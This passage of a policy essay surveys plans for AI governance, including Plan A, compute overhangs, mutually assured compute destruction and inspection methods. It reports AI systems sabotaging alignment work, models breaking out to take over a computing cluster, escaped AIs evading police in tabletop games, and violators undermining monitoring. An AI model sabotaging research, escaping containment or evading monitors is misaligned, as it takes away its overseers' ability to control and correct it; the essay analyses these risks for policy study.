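The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour stronger defences, but from different premises. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They fear that restricting who may have AI would concentrate power, so they prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, they would rather improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails than rely on a model that refuses to write them.

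The argument depends on dangerous uses spreading slowly enough for society to adapt. The cyberattacks of 2026 suggest that some uses spread much faster than others. Criminals can adopt a new tool as soon as it works, while a hospital has to test it, pay for it and train its staff, so slow adoption by careful organisations widens the attackers' lead. If AI progress were abrupt as well, the institutions meant to provide resilience would have even less time to build it.

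The researcher Nora Ammann offers a more detailed hopeful story, in which people and AIs form coalitions that benefit all their members. AI assistants make it easier to find agreements, negotiate them and check that everyone keeps them. The coalitions use part of their gains to build defences, which makes attacking them less attractive, and part to increase prosperity, which gives outsiders a reason to join. Even a very capable AI might prefer trading with such a coalition to fighting it.

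Ammann assumes that AI progress stays fairly gradual for at least a few years and that nobody dominates during that time. She accepts that a sudden takeoff is possible and that her story may not help much if one comes soon. An actor strong enough to defeat everyone else would have little reason to bargain.

Abrupt progress would also weaken Buterin's story, some parts more than others. Air filters and proven software that people had already installed would still offer some protection. Defences that need a second AI nearly as capable as the leading one would fail, because no such AI would exist. Buterin says his arguments become more convincing the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

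For defences to come first and keep people safe, three preconditions must hold:

1. Defenders get strong AI before attackers do.
2. Capable AI is widely available.
3. No one gains the power to overrule everyone else.

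## Will help, warning and agreement come in the right order?

Automated alignment research needs AIs good enough to help, and a slowdown needs governments alarmed enough to agree to one. Both conditions have to be met before anyone builds an AI that people can't contain. Even if both are eventually met, either could be met too late to be useful to the other.

### Useful but containable AI

Carlsmith's essay "AI for AI safety" describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems speed up the research. In the other, AI systems that are still safe to use improve alignment methods, security and people's ability to slow AI development when needed, which lets people safely use more capable systems. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

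Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AIs could radically improve safety but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Kokotajlo uses the same phrase for the capability level at which Plan A pauses. Better precautions raise the top of the range, and AIs can help design them. The bottom may differ by task. Carlsmith suggests that helping governments coordinate might take less capability than doing alignment research.

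Nothing keeps AI inside this range by default. Nobody knows how wide the range is, but suppose AI crosses it once the length of the software tasks it can finish has doubled four times. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, put the doubling time at roughly seven months, so the crossing would take about 28 months. If automated research made progress ten times faster, it would take less than three. As Leike warned, the AIs that do alignment research could also speed up AI research in general, so progress may accelerate just as they become useful. The time for automated alignment research therefore has to come from somewhere else, either an agreement to slow down or a developer's lead over its rivals.

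Carlsmith thinks that if the world can manage only limited restraint, it should save most of it for this range, where AIs can use the extra time. Some of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, illustrate why. The players limited compute so crudely that few people could work with advanced AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research. After several years the players had learned little. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

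But an early slowdown may not use up a limited supply of restraint. Carlsmith points out that a modest one could make a later slowdown easier, because governments would have practised coordinating and built some of the systems they need for it. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who plans to race ahead until disaster is close and slow down only at the last moment. A pause also has a drawback even inside the range, since AIs that stop improving can't offer better help.

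The range might also not exist, because AIs might become able to overpower people before they become very useful for safety, or because people might fail to get good work out of them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In one Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, models working on an open problem in AI safety improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. That is substantial help, though on a single problem. But in the Hugging Face incident, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out and also took over an OpenAI computing cluster. They came nowhere near overpowering humanity, but they defeated the kind of precaution that is meant to contain much stronger AIs.

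### Months or years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a hopeful ending in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, gains time by using up its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain is two months ahead when its researchers find signs that its best AI is sabotaging alignment work. The company slows down by a few months to rebuild its AIs so that they reason in writing people can follow, which makes them less capable but much easier to check. The researchers train many versions, read their reasoning, notice which ones are misaligned and change the training.

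By January 2028 they have an aligned system. In February its successor is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and in April the company has superintelligence. That leaves people about two months to use expert-level AIs to prepare for something far more capable. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. They can't be sure that the new system is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe.

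OpenBrain can delay only because it has much more compute and because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent down, by 40 percent in February. DeepCent, the Chinese company, doesn't become more cautious in response. It has no lead to give up, so it adopts an alignment method that merely looks promising and ends up with a misaligned superintelligence. The American AI then makes a deal with the Chinese one from a position of strength. An appendix to *AI 2027* explains that this ending is not a recommendation.

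Plan A allows far more time, but only about five years of it are spent with expert-level AIs. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the plan is to spend about ten years using these AIs to solve alignment, but in the story they arrive in the mid-2030s and the handover comes in 2040. Five years is still roughly 30 times as long as the two months in *AI 2027*, and it may be enough if Kokotajlo is right about what a billion trustworthy AIs could do. If the work takes ten years, 2040 is too early for the handover.

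Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment would probably take more than a year. In the hopeful ending he and his colleagues wrote in 2025, it takes only a few months, but they offered that ending as one possible outcome, and luck plays a large part in it.

No current lead is that long. IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models have historically been about eight months behind the best American ones, which is longer than the two months in *AI 2027* but shorter than Kokotajlo's year. The estimate is only a rough guide to how long a company could slow down, because it describes past releases and the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. The eight months are also the lead of the American industry as a whole. A company that slowed down alone might fall behind another American company much sooner, so using the whole lead would take a law or an agreement among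 the companies.

IFP wants the government to lengthen the lead, for instance by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and protecting trained models from theft. That would gain some time without China's consent. But a lead becomes harder to give up just when that time is most needed. Kokotajlo says a six-month gap matters little at ordinary speed but could become an enormous difference in capability during an intelligence explosion. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop while it is winning, and he agrees with them.

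### The warning problem

Governments are unlikely to accept a slowdown unless they can see a danger. But people will hand alignment research to AIs only if the AIs seem trustworthy, and AIs that seem trustworthy cause few scares. The cross-impact example had a similar difficulty, since a deal that prevented accidents also removed the reason for having it. Here the problem comes earlier and could stop governments from agreeing to a slowdown at all.

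The warning signs in *AI 2027* are weak, and each could have an innocent explanation. When researchers add random noise to copies of the suspect AI, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that examine the AI's internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Even then, in the worse ending, the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that in reality people might well never catch the AI.

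Later warnings are stronger but leave less time to act. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, most of which begin a few months before companies automate AI research. Kokotajlo says players acting as national leaders often let the race continue until an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, makes them reverse course. They then cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. The public in these games tends to be very angry but accomplish little.

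By the end of three or four games, governments had closed most data centres and agreed to rebuild AI slowly and openly. But the escaped AI that had frightened them into agreeing was still moving between laptops to avoid the police, so the agreement had to deal with the same AI that had served as the warning. At least one government was also running a covert project on smuggled chips.

These games are weak evidence about real leaders, because most start from the premises of *AI 2027* and the players know they are in an exercise about AI. The games do show how people behave when they have to defend a country's or company's interests turn by turn, and these players rarely stopped early.

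Help and warning conflict less than they first appear to, because the warning doesn't have to come from the AIs that do the research. Alexander expects several "Mythos moments" to persuade the American government to seek a deal. The name refers to the sudden jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A jump like that can frighten officials even if the AI does exactly what its developers want. One company's model could also cause an accident while another's does honest alignment work. A hopeful story can include both help and warning if the scare is bad enough to change policy but not so bad that nobody can recover.

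Trustworthy AIs could also tell people about the danger. In one exercise, AIs at several companies said they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster. If real executives behaved the same way, good advice from AIs would be a much less effective warning than a visible accident.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether warnings would prompt a response. The Hugging Face incident became public in July, and Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported similar but less serious cases. The AI company employees' petition, which also appeared in July, drew more than 1,300 signatures and some support from the companies' leaders. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment was going somewhat worse than he had expected a year or two earlier, and government somewhat better. This is roughly what one would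 hope to see if danger leads to action, but signing a petition or expressing support is much easier than slowing down.

The people best able to see the danger also work inside the companies. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-out. A federal bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to state whether internal use was involved. Without such a rule, a company could learn of a warning sign months before any government did.

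IFP also worries that if serious harm appears before officials have prepared, voters may panic and demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also limit the use of AI for defence and alignment. So governments need a plan ready before the public panics.

### Can inspectors be ready in time?

The AI Futures Project added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", to its draft so that inspection technology would be ready before the deal. In reality, nobody has started a programme on that scale.

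IFP describes several methods that researchers are working on. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which gives clues about whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Secure parts built into the chips could confirm how the chips are being used. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results with what the owner declared. An AI inspector could examine secret information, report only whether the owner had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped.

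In August 2026 IFP judged that none of these was mature. Most of the promising methods did not yet have working prototypes, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world worked in the field. These researchers also lacked equipment to practise on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building and attacking prototypes might cost tens of millions. Another option is to copy the data passing through a data centre's network cables for inspectors to check. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* assesses this approach and appeals urgently for engineers and entrepreneurs to help build it.

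Kokotajlo denies that a deal has to wait for any of this. He says inspectors could visit the data centres tomorrow, unplug the chips and touch them to check that they were cold. The governments could then build monitored data centres, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months in a crash programme. This would avoid the problem of order, but customers would lose the AI services they rely on. AIs running on those chips would also stop doing alignment research, so the deal would begin by removing much of the help it was meant to make time for. Voters and companies would be much harder to persuade, too.

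An early start matters a great deal if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date. A crash programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028, just in time. If governments waited for a scare in mid-2028, the programme would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. Inspectors would also need to find undeclared data centres, which is a job for intelligence agencies and could take longer.

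AI may be able to help build an inspection system before it can do much of the harder alignment work. Carlsmith lists monitoring devices for chips and trustworthy inspection among the things AIs could help develop. This suggests a better order for the hopeful story: AIs help build the inspection system, governments use it to make a deal, and more capable AIs use the time the deal provides to work on alignment. Someone would have to pay for the first step before there was much alarm, but the initial hardware is cheap enough that a government could start without being sure it would ever want a deal.

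### Would gradual progress remove the problem?

Richard Ngo thinks the AI Futures Project accepts the idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities too readily. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, so that in 10 to 20 years control over AI matters about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. He also expects AI to disrupt politics inside the United States and China well before superintelligence, making their leaders cautious. If he is right, people would have years to work with useful AIs and warnings would accumulate without a catastrophe, so the order of events would matter much less.

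Ngo's main evidence is the gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has done to the world. He thinks that someone shown today's test scores 10 or 20 years ago would have predicted far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, the loss of most office jobs or AIs with great political power. He isn't sure why this hasn't happened. AI systems might rely more on memorised patterns than people do, or slow steps elsewhere in the economy might hold them back. His favourite explanation is that clever workers don't automatically produce progress. He says that psychology has had many brilliant researchers but their work hasn't added up to a solid understanding of the mind, and that a billion AI researchers might have the same trouble.

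Kokotajlo replied that the detailed predictions he had been making since 2021 had been fairly accurate. He had overestimated AI's use in persuasion and underestimated how quickly AI companies' revenue would grow. He also said that speeding up AI research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. This second point is stronger, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while hospitals and law firms were still deciding which software to buy. Slow change elsewhere is therefore only limited comfort.

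Some of the evidence Ngo gave in July 2026 is also out of date. By December, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen sharply. Both developments make it harder to argue that high test scores have few consequences, though neither shows that AI research is about to accelerate.

The direct evidence on acceleration is divided. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Forecasts differ too. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, while a simple model from the research group METR projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP also points out that full automation might only maintain the current rate of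 progress, for example if good training data ran short.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the speed of AI progress with the share of research that AI does. Suppose AI went from doing half of a company's research to nearly all of it while the company's compute grew at its usual rate. If AI capabilities kept doubling every seven months, Ngo would be right about the speed. If the doubling time fell to three months and then to one, Kokotajlo would be right, leaving very little time to act on the discovery.

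IFP lists the figures that such a comparison needs, including how fast each company's internal models are improving and why, how much compute goes to experiments that AIs designed, and how often people review the AIs' work. Tests of released models could miss an acceleration while a company kept its newest models private. The law requires companies to publish very little of this information, and IFP would rather persuade them to share it than force them. But a company whose progress had suddenly sped up would have strong reasons not to share its figures voluntarily, and governments would need them most at that point.

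## Does building more compute during a pause make the pause unsafe?

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much compute the AIs doing the research can use. Plan A holds back AI software but lets companies keep building data centres, so by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as when the deal began. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks this could undo much of the good the deal does. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), he imagines people who stop a fire at the gates of their city and then build huge structures out of dry tinder to help them study it. The problem is also called a compute overhang, meaning chips and known techniques that an agreement keeps out of use and that would speed up AI progress if the agreement broke down.

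An overhang makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous and more likely. If the deal collapsed, companies would race to superintelligence faster than they would have without it, and people would have less time to notice mistakes. A secret project that could finish within a week might gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. A government that feared such a project would be tempted to start its own first. During the 2030s, more countries and companies acquire enough chips to try.

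### How much faster?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by roughly 25 to 100 percent a year until 2040. Davidson rounds this to a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He combines it with the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so if the pause broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster. If it broke down in 2040, after four steps, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would take a year without this growth would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

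*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by AI Futures Project, gives a factor of 6 instead of 5, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. The factor compounds at each step, so small differences in it become large ones by 2040.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Speed-up in 2033 | A year becomes | Speed-up in 2040 | A year becomes |
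|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 10 days | 1,300 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 6 days | 4,100 | 2 hours |

The rule probably doesn't hold over four steps. The project estimates that cutting compute to a tenth would make the explosion take six times as long. Applying that estimate in reverse four times assumes that extra chips keep helping as much as before. But some work has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose this work takes up one week of the original year. Speeding up everything else 25-fold would bring the total to about three weeks, which is close to Davidson's figure. Speeding it up 625-fold would still leave more than seven days, about 13 times as long as his figure for 2040.

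A country that broke the deal would also have only its own chips. America holds about 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and 35 percent in 2040, so its stock grows about 4,400-fold. By Davidson's rule, this makes an American explosion 350 times faster rather than 625. But companies would already have expert-level AIs by the late 2030s, so they would have less progress left to make. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about a month in 2033. The figures in hours deserve little trust, but even a few weeks would be much too short for the alignment work that Plan A is meant to allow.

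Assuming that compute matters less doesn't solve the problem, because the paper's case against covert projects relies on the same factor. If ten times the compute makes research 6 times faster, a covert project with a 200th of the compute goes about 60 times slower than legitimate research, ignoring any algorithms that leak to it. If the factor is 3.5, the covert project goes only about 18 times slower. A lower factor therefore makes the overhang smaller but hidden chips more dangerous.

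Whether the overhang is worth accepting also depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the new data centres could create the explosion that the deal was supposed to prevent.

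### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, which returns the world to roughly the amount of compute it had before. Each country keeps enough chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, to match what it owned before the deal.

The plan gives the United States and China two ways to stop each other from using new chips. Each country's new chips work only while they keep receiving coded messages from the other. In case someone finds a way around the codes, the United States also builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese troops could quickly seize them, and China builds its own in Canada. The plan assumes that the owners would destroy their chips rather than let a rival capture them.

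Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the data centres should be abroad because a Chinese missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. Seizing data centres in Mongolia would be less provocative. He also wants destroying them to be very expensive for whoever orders it, so that no government would threaten to do it over a tariff.

The host countries would have to agree. Kyle Corbitt, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because the United States could easily attack it. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take Canada's place, and that some would welcome the money and influence. A country like Mongolia might otherwise have no say over AI. But a host could seize or destroy the data centres, so negotiators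 would have to settle who else gets the power to do that.

### Detection and speed

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation quickly enough, that they could destroy the data centres in time, and that they would choose to do so.

If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over. Even if it was only half finished, the violator could have copied its AI's trained parameters and new algorithms to a safe place, ready to race to rebuild. Davidson expects a serious violator to undermine the monitoring equipment first, perhaps by having millions of expert-level AIs look for weaknesses. He suggests that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse such work, but the people who maintain the equipment need AIs to look for the same weaknesses.

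Kokotajlo thinks detection would be fast because companies would publish logs of their research as it happened. Rival companies and foreign governments could read them, whereas a company inspected once a month could break the rules unnoticed between visits. Publishing logs would work well against open violations, but less well against research that looks harmless in the logs, and Kokotajlo says his biggest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

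In the discussion beneath the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author compares this with detecting nuclear missiles. Radar stations can show that a launch has happened, and each side knows that the other can see it. An AI violation might be visible only to a panel of experts who disagree with each other. Leaders would then struggle to know when to act, and might act for the wrong reasons. For example, China might destroy everyone's data centres because its own economy depends on them less, or an unstable president might order the destruction over something unrelated to AI.

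Destroying the data centres also takes time. A violator could disable the shutdown codes in secret, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson would ban countries from keeping any military presence near their own data centres. He adds that if Europe catches up, some European data centres would be within China's reach but not America's. America would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could instead break the deal together.

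### Would the victim carry out the threat?

Davidson worries most about whether a country would be willing to destroy the other's data centres. If America breaks the deal, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or leave them standing and join the race. The table gives invented scores for how China would see each outcome. Zero means China keeps its economy and comes to no harm, and −100 means a disaster, such as an AI that nobody can control.

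| China's choice | If the American explosion would lead to disaster | If it would turn out harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the data centres | −20 | −20 |
| Leave them and race | −100 | 0 |

With these scores, China should destroy the data centres only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. If America has already copied its AI elsewhere, so that destruction prevents only half of the disasters, the threshold rises to about 33 percent. If China's economy has also come to depend twice as heavily on AI, so that losing the data centres scores −40, the threshold rises to 57 percent. Years of progress on alignment would probably also make leaders less afraid, so the threat could become less believable just as the overhang was largest.

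The rival might have to destroy far more than data centres. A violator that kept its chip factories could rebuild its data centres, and one with billions of robots could quickly rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia, the chip designer, persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against such destruction.

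The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. Under mutually assured destruction, fear of retaliation stops a country from launching its missiles first. In Plan A, the victim of the violation would be the first to destroy anything, so fear of retaliation would protect the violator by discouraging punishment. A country under nuclear attack may also have little left to lose by striking back, whereas China would still have its whole economy to lose.

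Davidson adds that destroying the new data centres would hurt China's chances in the race that followed. China would have more than half as much compute as America while the data centres stood, but only a tenth as much once both sides had only their stored chips left. Judging by these figures, America would be readier to punish a Chinese violation, because destruction would restore its large lead. The threat might therefore restrain China more than America.

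When 80,000 Hours put this problem to Kokotajlo, he agreed that it worried him. He described a scenario in which a new president favours AI and can point to some real progress on alignment. American companies start an intelligence explosion, and other countries are uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so America goes ahead. Kokotajlo argues that this is still better than an immediate race, because people have had years to study AI and the other countries hold back only because the danger seems fairly small.

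His argument works if governments judge the danger correctly. If they have made the mistake he fears most, the extra compute leaves them much less time to discover it. Davidson suggests taking the decision away from leaders by programming highly reliable AIs to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy. Governments would also have to trust AIs with that power well before the handover in 2040.

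### Deterrence without a treaty

An earlier proposal depends less on a single drastic choice. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate them through AI. They argue that this is already the default between great powers because states can sabotage each other's projects without any agreement. They have little faith in voluntary pauses, since armed forces want many of the capabilities that a pause would forbid.

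Under MAIM, a state can respond in stages. It might first spy on a project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its chips or power supply, and bomb the data centres only if all that failed. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend remote sites for data centres, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and inspections to reassure rivals that a project is harmless. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, Hendrycks described mutually assured compute destruction as a special case of MAIM and complained that *AI 2040* didn't cite his work. The authors apologised and promised to add a footnote.

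A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of total destruction, because a state that secretly ruins a training run doesn't automatically lose its own data centres, although it risks retaliation. If Plan A included such intermediate steps, governments could try something stronger than tariffs before they destroyed anything. But sabotage takes time, and a compute overhang reduces the time available. If a project needed a year, spies might uncover it and delay it repeatedly. If it needed only a week, a government might have to choose between bombing it and doing nothing, which is the choice Davidson expects leaders to avoid.

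### The case for building anyway

Plan A favors extra compute over better algorithms partly because extra compute may make alignment easier. A company short of compute might get more out of what it has by using smaller models that reason in "neuralese", patterns of internal activity that people can't read directly. With plenty of compute, it could use larger models that reason in readable text, as today's models mostly do. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage.

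Kokotajlo generalizes the argument. Researchers might find an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much compute. If the world's compute were growing fivefold a year, companies could make up the difference in less than 18 months, but with a fixed supply they would have to accept a large slowdown. The advantage of growing compute is greatest in the early 2030s, because at the slower growth rates later in the plan, a tenfold increase takes about three to ten years.

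He also suspects that AIs are more likely to become misaligned when their design changes than when they only get bigger, because the methods researchers used to align and control the old design may not work on the new one. People also can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips.

However, larger models may not stay readable. Lindsey warns that written reasoning may become less informative, and this could also apply to models that became more capable through size alone. Extra compute would let companies keep using readable designs, but researchers would still have to check that the text reflected what the AI was thinking.

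### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. If this deal broke down, companies could resume building, but that would take time, and they would have no vast supply of idle chips to switch over in a day. Under this plan, researchers would begin with less capable AIs whose reasoning people can read, and use their help to develop neuralese systems safely. Davidson thinks people will have to learn to align such systems eventually, because otherwise the unused algorithms would be a permanent danger.

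The main drawback is that new algorithms can leak to covert projects, which is a main reason Plan A relies on compute. Davidson suggests better security and a preference for algorithms that work well only with huge amounts of compute. Companies could also design their software and chips together, so that the software runs badly on a covert project's older chips. Nobody knows how well this would work. AI Futures Project lists how to encourage such algorithms as a topic that needs more research.

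A commenter on Forethought's site also objected that software progress would be harder to govern than compute and much less predictable, since someone might invent an AI that learned continuously from very little data. AI Futures Project thinks a plan that limited compute instead of algorithms might be easier to enforce than its own. Regulators would have to judge some research under either plan, but a ban on new data centres is simple to check.

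Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, so he mainly argues that starting with software keeps more options open. Governments will learn over time whether they can detect violations, eliminate covert projects and destroy data centres quickly. If they start with software and find that they can't align neuralese systems, they can still build more data centres, though slowly. If they start with hardware and find that the threat of destruction doesn't work, they would have to demolish data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on.

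Kokotajlo's point about algorithms weakens this argument, because software progress is also hard to reverse. Governments can destroy chips but may be unwilling to, while they can't make researchers forget an idea. Davidson's approach is therefore better if the greatest danger is that a deal collapses when the world is full of chips. Plan A's is better if a new algorithm is more likely to produce an AI that nobody can control, or if covert projects are hard to find.

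The two sides' views are close. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, though he worries that it would strengthen China. Kokotajlo called the alternative "very reasonable" and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres. According to the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to *AI 2040* prefers a similar version, which he calls Plan A*, and thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

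### When is building out the right choice?

In a supplement on the plan's assumptions, Larsen accepts that new data centres raise the cost of any failure in monitoring and would speed up a race if nobody destroyed them. He thinks building them is right only under three conditions:

1. Rapid progress has large benefits, mainly because covert projects are a serious threat.
2. Monitoring of the data centres is reliable.
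3. Mutually assured compute destruction is reliable.

These conditions may not all hold at the same time. Covert projects are most worrying early in the deal, before inspectors have had time to find hidden chips. But the monitoring equipment is also newest then, and nobody has tested the arrangements for destroying data centres. By 2040 in the story, the threat from covert projects has largely gone, and so has the main reason for rapid progress. Half of the tenfold increases in compute come in the first three years, when governments know least about whether the safeguards work.

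Governments could reduce this risk by building in stages, allowing more data centres only after inspectors had caught mock violations and the shutdown codes had worked in drills on real chips. A country could also keep its essential services running on stored chips, so that giving up the rest would do less harm. But drills can't show whether a president would sacrifice much of the economy to stop a rival, so governments would still be guessing about the safeguard the build-out depends on most.

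## Can powerful AI be both widely shared and tightly controlled?

An agreement that gives governments control over AI chips also gives them power over everyone who relies on AI. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, describes how a measure against one danger can make another worse. Some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, are reasons to restrict who can use the best models and who can see how they work. Others, such as a few people using AI to take over a country, are reasons to spread models widely and to make companies and governments open about their use of AI.

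Barak roughly sketches how this could end in disaster. Voters blame AI for job losses, opposition slows the building of data centres, and companies save their scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the AI companies and the security services have the best ones. Rumours spread about what these models can do. China stops releasing its own models openly and begins a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

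He concludes that neither extreme would work and that governments should aim restrictions at specific, measurable risks. Plan A is also meant to combine the two approaches, by making research public, keeping trained models inside guarded data centres and letting customers around the world use them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, because a few chief executives or a president would control "giant armies of supergeniuses".

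### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, AI companies publish their code, experiments and training methods almost as soon as they produce them. They withhold the trained parameters, customers' data and some of the training data. Anyone can rent computing time in the data centres where companies develop new models, and can use it to run experiments, even on half-trained models. To make models harder to steal, the plan limits the information leaving these centres to about a megabyte a second and stores a copy of it all in a public database.

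This limit protects very large models much better than smaller ones. Astral Codex Ten describes bandwidth so low that copying a model out would take decades. At a megabyte a second, copying would take that long only for models larger than about 600 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than 12 days if thieves could use the whole allowance. Inspectors would therefore also have to recognise stolen data among the published material.

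The main reason given for publishing research is that it should improve regulation. Today the experts who know most about a new model usually work for the company that made it, so regulators depend on people with an interest in the answer. When the research group METR assessed risks at four AI companies, it had to choose its questions in advance, the companies could redact their answers, and for months only a few METR staff could see everything. If the research were public, rivals and academics could look for mistakes without knowing beforehand what to ask for.

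Publication would also make it harder for a company to train an AI that secretly serves its owner, because outsiders could trace how the AI acquired its values. More people could do alignment research on the latest models. Companies would have less reason to develop risky designs such as neuralese, since competitors could copy any advance at once. But companies might also avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them.

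The greatest drawback is that covert projects can read the research too. Plan A gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three levels of secrecy. The last column of the table is a calculation of how much more efficient covert training could become, assuming that legitimate research makes training 100 times more efficient and that the leaked share applies to the exponent. A 50 percent leak would then make covert training 10 times more efficient.

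| Who sees the research | Share that leaks | Gain for a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67% | 22-fold |
| Researchers and auditors at guarded sites, who send out edited reports | 47% | 9-fold |
| Only people at guarded sites, who may not leave | 14% | 2-fold |

On these figures, full publication would make a covert project more than ten times as efficient as it would be under the strictest secrecy. *AI 2040* accepts this because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. But one reader pointed out that publication is irreversible. If inspectors later found more hidden chips than they expected, governments could stop companies from publishing new research, but covert projects would still have the research already published.

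### Should governments restrict ideas?

Some critics want controls on ideas as well as chips. One argues that if researchers communicate freely, they will probably find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and limits on data centres would then achieve little. The critic notes that the United States has restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons, and that Google gave away the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on. The critic proposes that AI researchers should need security clearances and could go to prison for sharing discoveries, and that American and Chinese officials should work in each other's laboratories.

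Kokotajlo replied that such rules would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant asked how a deal could survive once both governments knew a secret algorithm that either could run without the other noticing. The critic agreed that this would be very bad but thought any delay was worth having. Secrecy might therefore gain time, but it would not give the two governments a lasting reason to trust each other.

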